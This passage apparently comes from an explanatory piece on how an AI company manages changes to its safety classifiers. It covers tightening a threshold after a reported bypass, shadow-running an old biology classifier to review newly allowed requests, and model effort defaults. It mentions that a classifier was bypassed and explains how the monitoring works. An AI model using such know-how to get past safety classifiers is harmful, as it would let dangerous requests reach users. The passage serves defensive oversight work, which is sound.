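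| A stricter threshold after a reported bypass | Emergency | Two people on call | The reported attack and a short set of harmless requests | Same-day warning of extra blocks | Too many urgent, harmless requests blocked; switch to a safer alternative |

Running the broader tests on every affected model before releasing the length limit in Claude Code would probably have helped more than requiring a second signature.

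The lower effort setting belongs in the major class because it deliberately gives up some quality for speed, and someone with authority over the product should decide whether to accept that trade-off. The number of users who switch back would be a poor rollback condition, since most people keep the default. A randomised trial could compare how often people abandon or repeat a task at each setting. After the reversal, Anthropic chose an even higher default for Opus 4.7 than for its other models, so the baseline should record the default effort setting separately for each model.

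After loosening a biology classifier, a company can't rely on complaints to find the additional harmful requests that get through. It could instead keep the old classifier running in the background and review the requests that only the new one allows. In the earlier example with 10 million daily requests, about one in 112,500 of these newly allowed requests would be harmful, compared with one in 2 million among all unflagged requests. Another model could read all the newly allowed requests and send the most worrying ones to a person.

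For the emergency change, restoring the old threshold would let the attackers back in. If the stricter threshold blocks too many urgent questions, the company could send the affected topic to a weaker model while it trains a more precise classifier, which would be a separate change with its own tests. When Anthropic did this for Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced the new classifier 18 days after the US government's order, whereas a company can change a threshold within minutes.
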